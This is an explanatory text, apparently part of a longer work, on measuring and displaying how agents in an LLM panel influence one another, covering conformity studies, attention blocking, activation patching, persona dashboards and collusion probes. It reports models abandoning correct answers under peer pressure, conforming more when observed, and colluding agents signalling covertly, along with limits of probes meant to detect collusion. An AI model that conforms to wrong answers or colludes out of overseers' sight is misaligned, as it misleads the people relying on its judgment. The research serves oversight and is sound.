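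In message 7 of the launch discussion, the safety reviewer gives last year's cold test as its reason for approving. If the reviewer behaves like these agents, it may have settled on its answer as soon as it had read the earlier messages, and may have produced the sentence about the cold test afterwards. The stated reason could still be accurate, because the cold test could be what settled the answer. Even so, a display that draws a line from message 5 to message 7 based on that sentence should mark the line as a stated reason.

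### The argument, the answer and the name attached

The researchers next tested which part of a peer's message has the effect. They gave agents the full message, only its final answer, only its reasoning with the final-answer line removed, or nothing from the peer. On Qwen, the bare answer shifted the adoption margin by 0.59 logits and the reasoning by 1.31, so the share due to reasoning was

1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) = 69%

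The share was 60% on Gemma. On questions about values, it was between 66% and 70% on all three models. These shares probably overstate the role of the argument, because the reasoning often shows which answer it supports even without its last line.

The separate effects of the answer and the argument also don't always sum to the effect of the full message. On Qwen, the sum was nearly the same as the full message's effect. On Llama it was 0.69 logits lower, and on Gemma it was 0.43 logits higher. A chart that split a message's influence into one bar for the answer and one for the argument would therefore have been accurate for only one of the three models.

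An agent's answer also depends on who seems to have written a message. Each agent's prompt labels one response as the agent's own previous opinion. The researchers swapped the text under that label with the text of a peer who disagreed, keeping the wording of both the same. The answer in whichever text had the "own opinion" label gained 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma, enough to double its odds on Qwen and nearly quadruple them on Gemma. Moving the labelled text to another place in the prompt changed the margin by about 0.03 logits at most.

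In another test, the prompt described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows the change in the adoption margin, in logits.

| Model | Professor instead of ordinary person | Strong record instead of poor | Professor with poor record instead of no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.08 | +0.56 | −0.20 |
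| Llama | +0.01 | +0.88 | −0.99 |
| Gemma | +0.79 | +1.91 | −0.97 |

The stated record had a larger effect than the title in every model, although nothing in the prompt supported it. A designer who tells the other agents that the engineer is "reliable on questions like this" may therefore give the engineer influence before it has written a message.

Descriptions of how agents relate to one another can have similar effects. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how much they liked, trusted or followed one another, and left the debate procedure unchanged. On opinion questions, teams with wholly positive relations reached consensus more often than teams with wholly negative ones. On factual questions, teams with wholly positive relations usually gave less accurate final answers than teams told nothing about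 their relations. In a fishing simulation, even telling agents that all their relations were neutral changed the results, compared with telling them nothing.

A persona's label is thus one cause of the decision, and a transcript containing only the messages omits it. A display should show how the other agents are described in each agent's prompt, next to the messages those agents wrote. An overseer can also measure the label's effect by replaying the discussion with the same messages under different names.

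### Blocking the path through attention

Attention is the obvious route by which a peer's message could reach an agent's answer. To test this, the researchers set the attention weight a(i, j) to zero whenever token j belonged to the message of a peer who disagreed and token i came after the peers' messages. They did this in every attention layer and compared the effect with that of replacing the message with neutral filler:

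share of influence removed = [m(normal) − m(blocked)] / [m(normal) − m(filler)]

where m is the adoption margin. If the margin is 1.0 normally, −1.0 with filler and −0.6 with blocking, then blocking has removed 1.6/2.0, or 80%, of the influence.

The share was 80% on Qwen, 132% on Llama and 117% on Gemma. A share above 100% means blocking lowered the margin by more than removing the message did, and the researchers treat it as all of the influence.

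They attribute the difference to how the models are built. The program can block attention in every layer of Llama and Gemma, but in only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers. The other 24 are recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text and update it at each token. After the model reads the peer's message, this summary contains information from it, and the recurrent layers have no weights between pairs of tokens that the program could set to zero.

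A test without blocking supports this explanation. The researchers copied the activations for a description of a peer with a strong record into a run whose prompt described a peer with a poor record. At layer 12, this transferred 24% of the better record's effect in Qwen but only 3% in Llama. By that depth, the information had apparently already moved to later tokens in Llama, whereas some of it had yet to move in Qwen. However, the comparison includes only one model with recurrent layers and two without, and the models also differ in other ways.

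Most of the peer's influence also reached the answer indirectly. When the researchers blocked attention to the peer's message only from the token at which the model names its answer, they removed about 20% to 30% of the influence. The tokens in between had attended to the message and passed information on. An attention map for the answer token alone would therefore miss most of a peer's influence, and on a model like Qwen even a map of all the attention weights would be incomplete.

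Detecting information in a model's activations doesn't show that the information affects the model's answer. The researchers could tell from Qwen's activations whether the prompt described a professor or an ordinary person, with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the professor title barely changed Qwen's answers.

### Three agents that count as one voter

A majority vote corrects errors only if the voters make different mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the agents' correctness across many questions. It is 0 if one agent's being right tells you nothing about the others, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Three agents are then worth

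effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The result is 3 when ρ = 0, 3/2 = 1.5 when ρ = 0.5, and 3/2.9, or about 1.03, when ρ = 0.95.

The researchers extended the debate to twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. On questions that had a reference answer and on which the agents initially disagreed, the three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. In the reflection condition, where agents reconsidered alone, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. By the last round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflection groups.

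Agents who are always right together also have a correlation of 1, so a low number of effective voters isn't bad in itself. But after three rounds, debate beat a majority vote on the agents' initial answers by only 1.2 percentage points in accuracy on Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 on Llama. Unanimous wrong answers became more common than in reflection, rising from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions on Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% on Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points on Gemma.

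When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When that majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously adopted its answer 76% of the time. Without communication, the figures were 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

The launch panel's final 3–0 is therefore little better as evidence than the 2–1 before it. If each agent answered alone before the discussion, a display should show those answers next to the final tally. The number of effective voters can't replace them, because ρ describes agents over many questions and is undefined for a single decision.

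On Qwen, debate increased unanimity most on moral trade-offs (by 37 percentage points) and public policy (by 34). People might want a panel of different viewpoints on such questions, and there is no reference answer for judging whether the agreement was an improvement.

### How many peers, and whose side they are on

The agents in *Who Convinced Whom?* write their own messages. Other researchers script the peers' messages, which is less realistic but lets them change one thing at a time. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 downloadable models answer questions alone, then told them what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the peers' wrong one. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and difficult science, respectively,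 while SimpleQA asks for facts without offering options.

| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority was wrong, one peer was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four were wrong and claimed to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four were wrong and gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

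Agents changed their answers more often when more peers were wrong, but peers who claimed certainty were less persuasive. Adding a one-line reason increased the effect of four bare answers by only 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points. The Qwen agents read each other's full responses, which have more room for a persuasive argument, so the 69% share for reasoning on Qwen may not conflict with this result.

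On MMLU, four unanimous peers caused the most resistant model to abandon 1.8% of its correct answers and the least resistant to abandon 83.7%. A model's number of active parameters did not predict how easily its peers could sway it.

On MMLU, one instruction meant to reduce conformity raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers they corrected when their peers were right fell by 15.3 points. Reasoning before answering improved both, though only in subjects such as mathematics where a model can work out the answer. An agent whose row in a position table never changes may therefore be well informed, or its instructions may just make it hard to persuade.

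A model's response to its peers also depends on whether they belong to its own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) presented 12 models with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even arbitrary labels had an effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a blue majority in 16.4% of trials and a green one in 4.2%.

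A dissenter's group label could reverse the effect of a correct answer. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority shared the model's group and one peer from the other group gave the right answer. A correct dissenter from the majority's group made no significant difference. By contrast, Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter among unlabelled peers reduced conformity on all three question sets.

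When Soffer and colleagues had the models reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%, and most effects of group identity became too small to detect. Identity labels are therefore a greater concern for agents that answer immediately. In a panel, "engineer" and "regulator" might work like group labels, but these experiments did not test professional roles.

### Influence with no speaker

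*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tests whether any of this is social influence by removing the speaker. Hu and Qu asked each model a multiple-choice question, inserted text after its answer, and asked again. The table shows how often six small models changed a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
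| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Named peers in conversational language | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The letter stood for the wrong option that the model found most plausible. When the six lines named a nonexistent option, the rate was only 15.2%, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence, and that its source only changes how much weight they give it. Attributing the answer to a retrieved reference work instead of a person gave a rate of 80.4%, about the same as attributing it to the expert panel. In a separate test on two models, six copies of the same line without a speaker overturned 74.7% of correct answers, while six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%. On this reading, most of what looks like peer pressure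 is a response to text, and a benchmark will overstate the role of peers unless it includes a condition with no speaker.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested whether models conform for social reasons by having them vote on questions where peers had no evidence to offer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Each model had a stated preference, and the peers it consulted preferred the other option. Four of six models followed the peers more often when told that everyone would see their vote than when told the ballot was anonymous. Adding that the vote would affect a later evaluation increased conformity in five models, and adding that the group would keep working together increased it in four. The peers' opinions were the same in each comparison, so the increases are hard to explain as a response to evidence.

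Bito and colleagues call this normative conformity, which means going along with a group to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Their results show the behaviour but don't establish the motive, because a model trained on human writing might be continuing the text in the way people usually behave when others are watching. The two readings are compatible, since an assertion could have a large effect without a speaker and the social setting could add to it. Hu and Qu's own figures are consistent with this, as the expert panel raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points over the lines without a speaker.

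For the launch director, the question is whether to credit the engineer or the claim about the cold test. A replay can test this by replacing message 5 with an unsigned note that contains the same claim. If the panel approves just as often, the claim would have had the same effect from any source, and a display that credits the engineer personally would mislead.

### From copies of one model to a panel of personas

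The agents in *Who Convinced Whom?* are three copies of a model with 8 to 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. They have no roles, private information or lasting instructions to defend a point of view. A safety reviewer prompted to insist on evidence might change its answer less often, or might write its reasoning before settling on an answer. The forced-answer test also needs a fixed set of options, so it would suit a summarising agent that must begin its answer with "approve" or "postpone", but not a panel that drafts a policy.

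Panels that mix different models may behave differently again. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired seven models on three classification tasks and measured how far one model's answer and explanation shifted the other's choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the shift depended more on the model receiving the answer than on the model giving it. Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across receiving models and 0.10 across giving models. Even a model that answered consistently could be swayed. Gemma-27B gave the same label every time for 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm task, yet its average shift when a peer disagreed was 0.89.

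In 7% to 15% of exchanges on average, depending on the task, the listener became surer of its original answer after reading the opposing one. Mixing models had no consistent effect. GPT-OSS-20B was easier to sway with a copy of itself than with other models, while Llama-70B was easier to sway with other models. A designer who switches the safety reviewer to another model could therefore change how much influence the engineer has without editing the engineer's prompt.

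## Displays of what happens inside the model

The launch panel's agents all run on one model, so the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training) produce every message. The safety reviewer's calls differ from the engineer's only in their prompts and in the activations the model computes from them. A diagram that gave each agent its own region of the network would therefore be wrong, but a display can still show how the model used one agent's message while writing another's.

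Because only text passes between separate calls, the launch director needs two measurements to follow the cold test from message 5 to the decision, one from the call that wrote message 7 and another from the call that wrote message 8. Suppose message 5 raises the probability that the reviewer concedes from 0.2 to 0.8, and the concession raises the probability of approval from 0.4 to 0.9. If message 5 affects the decision only through the reviewer, its influence is

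(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.3

which matches the invented result of the replay. The multiplication works because both factors are changes in probability, and most internal measurements are not. If message 5 received 20% of the attention in one call and message 7 received 30% in the next, the product, 6%, would not be message 5's share of the decision.

When one model writes the whole dialogue in a single call, the measurements need no chaining, but the personas still share all their weights.

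### Attention and the length of a message

To compare agents by attention, a program can take the weights at the token where the summarising agent names its decision, average them over the model's attention components, and add them up over each agent's messages. Suppose the budget officer had written 300 tokens with an average weight of 0.0005, and the safety reviewer 30 tokens with an average weight of 0.003:

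budget officer: 300 × 0.0005 = 0.15

safety reviewer: 30 × 0.003 = 0.09

A bar chart of the totals puts the budget officer first. A heat map of the same weights colours the reviewer's words six times as strongly. Both are accurate, but the director would name the budget officer from the bar chart and the reviewer from the heat map. Neither display shows the vectors v(j) that the weights multiply. A token with a large weight adds little to the activation if its vector is small, and the contributions of two tokens can cancel.

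In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could often give a text classifier the same prediction, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a second possible explanation doesn't rule out the first, and that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, credit this debate with helping to push the field towards methods that intervene in the computation. Those methods have since given each side some support. The blocking experiments in *Who Convinced Whom?* showed that attention carries peers' influence, but the size of a weight doesn't measure how much influence it carries.

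### Attribution

Attribution methods score each input token by its effect on the output. ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus, offers three. Saliency uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the token's vector changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these rates along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how much the output changes.

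A plain gradient can mislead when the model is nearly certain. If the choice is between "approve" and "postpone", and z is the difference between their logits, then

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and the probability changes with z at the rate P(1 − P). That rate is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when P is 0.99. A message that helped make the summarising agent nearly certain can therefore look about 25 times weaker than the same message would in an undecided model. Integrated gradients reduces this problem because its path can pass through the stretch where the model was still undecided.

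Occlusion comes closest to measuring influence as defined for the launch. Hiding message 5 means deleting it from the summarising agent's prompt and re-running that one call. If the model gives access to token probabilities, this takes two runs instead of a hundred, but it still misses the message's effects on the other agents. *TriEx* (2026) argues more generally that attribution to the input misses how agents' beliefs change as they interact. A heat map of message 8 might highlight the reviewer's concession, but it would not show that the concession depended on the engineer.

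### Activation patching

Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to find where in the network a difference between the runs arises. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) applied it to peer pressure in *Not Just RLHF*. They took 400 multiple-choice humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly alone, then showed it messages, written in advance by three other models, that all argued for the same wrong answer. Llama gave up its correct answer on 75.75% of the questions.

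The researchers ran the model once on the question alone and once with the messages. They repeated the second run and, at one layer, overwrote the activation at the last token with the one from the first run. If P is the probability of the correct answer, then

share restored = [P(patched) − P(with messages)] / [P(alone) − P(with messages)]

The peers' messages had lowered P by 0.764 on average. Patching at layers 10 to 12 restored nothing. Patching at layer 14 restored 0.289, or 38% of the loss, and at layer 16 it restored 0.668, or 87%. From layer 18 on, patching recovered 96.8% of the loss. An early patch fails because later layers draw on the peers' messages again. A patch at layer 18 works because little more of the pressure reaches the last token after that. Patching each layer's components separately showed that the effect came from attention, while the other main component, which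 processes each token separately, made no measurable contribution.

This is causal evidence, unlike an attention map. The same window of layers also appeared in a second model, Mistral-7B. But the curve doesn't show how much each of the three peers contributed, because the clean run leaves out all three. To measure the engineer's effect alone, the program would have to compare the full prompt with one that lacks only message 5.

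The same experiments also found that the subject's answers depended on how its input was tagged. Chat models receive input in turns, each tagged with its source, such as the user, the model's own earlier output or a tool. The subject gave up 75.75% of its correct answers when messages were under the user tag, 97.75% when identical messages were under the tag for its own output, and 98.0% when they were under the tool tag. The tag mattered most when the peers disagreed. When three of four peers were wrong, the subject gave way on 12.75% of questions under the user tag and 60.25% under the tag for its own output. A log of a panel should therefore record the tag the controlling program gave each message, because two agents can read the same words under different tags.

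### Features and circuit graphs

An activation mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A person or another model then names each feature based on the texts in which it is most active. A display could list the features active just before the reviewer wrote message 7, perhaps one for consensus and one for cold weather.

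The names given to features are hypotheses. Kumarappan and Mujoo found features that seemed to respond to statements such as "all three agree", but only one in four still did so in short artificial examples. Seven of nine features for ordinary reasoning about the humanities passed the same test. They also reset the 100 features that peer pressure had changed most to their usual values. The probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to the other wrong options. Resetting the features therefore removed part of the peers' influence but did not restore the model's original judgment.

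A circuit graph links features across layers with lines that show how one influences the next, from the words of the prompt to the output. ELIA draws these graphs for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It first trains a simplified substitute that reproduces the model's internal signals with few active features. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the graph starts with features for articles and country-related words in the early layers and ends with features for geographical knowledge in the late layers.

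Non-specialists can't read such a graph unaided, so ELIA uses a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to explain the picture in words. The same model then splits the explanation into separate claims, which ELIA checks against the data behind the picture. In Eidt and Feldhus's tests, between 86.8% and 91.8% of the claims about attribution heat maps passed, depending on the method, as did between 96.0% and 97.8% of those about circuits. This check covers only whether the explanation matches the picture, so Eidt and Feldhus also tested whether the picture matched the model being explained. When they removed the features and paths that the graph had singled out, the output probability changed much more than when they removed random ones.

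The example prompt is five words long, but a summarising agent's prompt contains an entire debate. Each call in the launch discussion would also need its own graph.

### Whether an agent that gave in had changed its mind

In message 7, the safety reviewer declares its objection answered. The transcript can't show whether the model still represented the objection at that moment. Ni and Zou (2026) studied a simpler version of this question in *Silent Dissent*. They first tried to read an agent's own answer, a letter, from its activations while it stated a different one. In a trial where a coordinator had dictated which letter to report, their readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. They therefore looked for a premise that nobody had written down.

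An agent had to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To get from the church to Madrid, the model needs the intermediate step "Spain". Scripted peers then unanimously said "Rome". Neither "Spain" nor "Italy" appeared anywhere in the transcript. At the token where the agent began its second answer, the researchers translated the activation h of a middle layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

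scores = W · norm(J · h)

In the Jacobian lens, W is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and norm rescales its input. J is the average effect that a small change at this layer has on the last layer. The older logit lens leaves out J, so it treats a middle layer as if it were the last one.

Each reading in the table is the share of cases in which "Spain", or its equivalent, was among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated place. The models' vocabularies contain between 128,256 and 262,144 tokens. The readings cover only agents that adopted the wrong answer given by three peers.

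| Model | Gave in, own earlier answer visible | Reading | Gave in, own earlier answer hidden | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that said "Rome" often still had "Spain" in their activations. When the agents' own earlier answers were hidden, this happened in all four models, so the models can infer the premise from the question alone. Hiding those answers also turned Qwen3.5-4B from the most resistant model into the most compliant. Whether a panel shows its agents their own earlier answers can therefore affect how far their agreement can be trusted.

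To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou added the direction for "Spain" to the activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the most likely next token in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and in the other two models the premise had no effect. These tests were exploratory, and they picked the best strength for the added direction afterwards.

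A positive reading shows that the model computed the premise, not that the agent "believed" it. A reading near zero is even weaker evidence of what the agent believes. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular premise whatever they believed, the reading for the original premise fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or lower in the other models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Counting the readings as secret votes didn't improve accuracy either. When three copies of each model debated freely, the most common stated answer in the first round after their initial answers was right at least as often as the most common answer read from the activations (0.76 against 0.71 in Qwen3.5-4B).

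The method would need changes for the launch. It relies on a premise that is absent from the transcript, but the prompt for message 7 contains the reviewer's own objection, so a lens that found "valve" or "frost" there might be detecting words the model had just read.

### Persona directions and dashboards

Most of these displays are for researchers, but *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, an early dashboard for ordinary users. TalkTuner uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on an open model's activations, to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It shows these estimates beside the chat and updates them during the conversation. Users can also alter the estimates and see how the chatbot's replies change.

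Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, turned the display round to show the chatbot's character instead of the user's. For each trait, such as empathy, they had a language model write five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 situations. Llama-3.2-3B answered every combination, which gave 400 replies per trait. Another model then discarded replies that did not express the intended side of the trait. The persona direction is

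v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

Their later version, which Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, describe, scores an activation a by how far it extends along that direction:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If v = (3, 4) and the activation is a = (6, 3), the score is s = (18 + 12) / 25 = 1.2. If the activation at the next turn is (1, 3), the score falls to (3 + 12) / 25 = 0.6.

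Both versions draw the scores as a sunburst, a ring with one segment per trait, which extends further outwards the more strongly the model expresses that trait. The designers preferred a circle because readers of a list or bar chart give too much weight to whatever is at the top. The 2025 display scores the chatbot's instructions before the first reply, while the 2026 display updates at every turn and has a second panel that plots how a chosen trait has drifted over the conversation. The 2026 scores come from the activation at the last token of the user's message, so they predict how strongly the reply will express each trait.

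To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had a model write instructions for each trait at ten levels, from 1 to 10. The scores followed the levels closely, with R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Three people who rated a sample of the instructions were off by about one level on average. This shows that the scores track a character requested in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that they detect a change that develops gradually during conversation, which is the purpose of the drift panel. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies such changes more directly. It averages activations over each turn of long conversations in three open models and projects them onto the main direction along which roles differ. The models drifted away from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally kept it in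 conversations about coding.

A designer could build a direction for caution in the same way and plot the safety reviewer's score before messages 3 and 7. Because the agents share weights, one direction works for the whole panel and their scores have a common scale, whereas agents on different models would each need their own direction. The prompt for message 7 also contains the budget officer's warnings about delay, so a lower score there might reflect the text the model had just read more than the reviewer's position. A cautious agent can also approve a launch, so the score can't replace the position table.

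### Measurements across several agents

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on each agent and combined the results into a group score to detect agents that secretly work together. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on a card game in which colluding agents signalled to one another in public. The best method for each of four models scored 0.99 to 1.00, where guessing would score 0.5. The probes worked only partly on agents that had started to collude without being told to.

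Earlier tests may overstate how well probes detect collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that every colluding agent in those tests had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could be detecting the instruction rather than the decision to collude. Similarly, a probe that distinguishes the safety reviewer from the budget officer in a persona panel may only be detecting their role instructions, which the overseer can already read.

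In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) draw a graph of which agents' activations share information. The strength of each line is the mutual information between two agents' activations, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A program then splits the graph where the connections are weakest relative to those within each group. Suppose four agents form two pairs, with mutual information of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between any two agents from different pairs. The lines total 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.0, and the four lines between the pairs account for 0.4, or 20%. A low share like this suggests two separate groups.

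The method recovered known groups among small networks that the researchers had trained to coordinate. The part with a language model used positions in a single model's text in place of separate agents, and the prompt described who worked with whom. Mutual information has no direction, so it can't show which agent influenced which. Two agents that read the same transcript will share information even if neither has affected the other, and agents on a panel like the launch's have nearly all their input in common.

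To show influence from one agent to another and on to a decision, somebody has to change the internal state and let the conversation continue. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* takes this approach in games between agents. The researchers remove a direction from an agent's activations and have the agents generate all the later moves afresh. With the persona score s, removing a direction means

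new activation = a − s · v

In the two-number example, this gives (6, 3) − 1.2 × (3, 4) = (2.4, −1.8), which scores 0 on v. For the launch, the program could remove caution while the reviewer writes message 3, then count how often the panel still postpones. Like any other replay, this would measure a change in the probability of the decision, but the program would be altering a disposition inside the model instead of a message.

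### Closed models and agents without a transcript

Outsiders can't use any of these methods except occlusion on a closed commercial model, which is why Karny and colleagues had to run an open model themselves. An overseer of a closed system can instead feed the transcript to a separate open model and study that model's activations. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the seven-player board game Diplomacy, though the model trained to play it, Qwen3-235B, was itself open. The researchers ran records of its games through a Gemma model with a dictionary of about 262,000 features, and looked for features that became more or less common during Qwen's training.

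Single features were often uninformative, so the researchers grouped similar ones. Of 29 groups, 26 helped language models tell early games from late ones, compared with 9 of 20 single features. One group corresponded to the player's habit of adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. However, some features that looked helpful hindered human readers. Because the features describe the text as Gemma processed it, they can reveal patterns in what the agent wrote, but not what happened inside the model that wrote it.

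Agents can also exchange activations instead of text, and *Who Convinced Whom?* cites several systems that do. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, argue that groups of agents can still be inspected because they interact in natural language, even though agents' accounts of themselves can be deceptive or incomplete. Without text, a timeline could still mark when the engineer sent something to the reviewer, but the overseer would have no message to read. A lens could list the words closest to the activation, though an activation need not correspond to any sentence. If the controlling program stored the exchanged activations, it could replace one of them, replay the conversation and measure the effect on the decision. The launch director would then know how much the engineer had influenced the approval, but could not learn that a cold test had played a part.

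## Several voices inside one model's reasoning

The company in the launch example could drop its panel and put the question to a single reasoning model. Developers train such models to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Kim and colleagues claim that these traces often contain a debate among perspectives with different personalities and expertise, although nobody asked for personas. They call this a society of thought and claim that it helps the model find correct answers. They take no position on whether the model simulates a group of people or one mind that imagines such a group.

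If they are right, the launch director has as much reason to look for voices in a trace as for agents in a transcript. But a trace has no speaker names, so any display of its voices depends on where a program marks the change from one voice to the next.

### Counting voices in 8,262 problems

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary instruction-tuned models, which follow requests but have no special training in long reasoning. Two of the four, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, come from the same base models as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, respectively, so they are the natural comparison.

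A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in every trace. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the reasoning model's traces contained each behaviour at least twice. It compares answers to the same problem and corrects for trace length.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
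| Shifting to another idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Setting views in conflict | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Conflict is the behaviour closest to a debate, and DeepSeek-R1's excess of 1.2 points is too small to distinguish from zero. The raw counts show a larger gap, with an average of 3.19 conflicts per trace for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.50 for DeepSeek-V3, but they are not adjusted for length. The forum post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* quotes a summary of the study describing conversational behaviour as "hundreds to thousands of percent higher" than in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some of the raw counts differ by that much, but the table is a better guide to differences in reasoning style.

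After controlling for the other behaviours and the length of the trace, each additional conflict or shift of perspective was associated with a slightly lower chance of a correct answer. This doesn't show that disagreement does harm, because a language model may correct itself more when an attempt is going badly.

In a separate step, the judge estimated how many perspectives a trace contained, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each, described the expertise of each, and assigned every token to one of them. In DeepSeek-R1's answer to a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including a methodical planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions and a sceptical verifier. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives, compared with only one in DeepSeek-V3's version. One of the seven objected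 that a suggestion added an idea the original lacked.

### What a trace coloured by speaker would get wrong

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 public debates among two to eight people, after removing the speakers' names and merging each debate into one block of text. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. Weighting these results by the number of voices it detected in the models' traces gives an overall accuracy of 73%.

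Colouring a trace by speaker at that accuracy would put more than a quarter of the text in the wrong colour. Even the 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because with two speakers, assigning every word to the more talkative one would be right for at least half of the words.

The judge's errors matter most for a voice that says little. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens has four voices, one of which wrote only 100 tokens, and the judge labels 69% of each voice's tokens correctly. It gives the quiet voice's colour to 69 of that voice's own tokens. It also mislabels 279 of the other 900, and if it spreads them evenly over the three wrong colours, 93 of them get the quiet voice's colour. That colour then covers 162 tokens, more than half of which belong to other voices. If only the quiet voice mentioned the frozen valve, the launch director could easily misread what it contributed.

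An average over tokens also doesn't distinguish a boundary misplaced by a few words from a whole objection assigned to the wrong voice. The first error would hardly matter to the director, but the second could make a voice appear to contradict itself. A designer could run the judge several times and leave a passage grey wherever the runs disagree.

The judge's error rate on reasoning traces is unknown because traces, unlike the debates, have no real speakers to compare its labels with. Every debate also had at least two speakers, so the check can't show how often the judge finds several speakers when there is only one. The judge found a single voice in DeepSeek-V3's rewriting, so it doesn't always find several, but DeepSeek-V3 also corrects itself less, which might explain the result.

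### The same words as several speakers or one

The judge probably creates some of the speakers itself, because its instructions tell it to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives. The possible signs of a new perspective include "wait", "but" and "actually", a move from calculating to checking, and a move from one subproblem to the next. Someone checking their own arithmetic aloud would count as several perspectives under these criteria, and each would be assigned a personality using the questionnaire.

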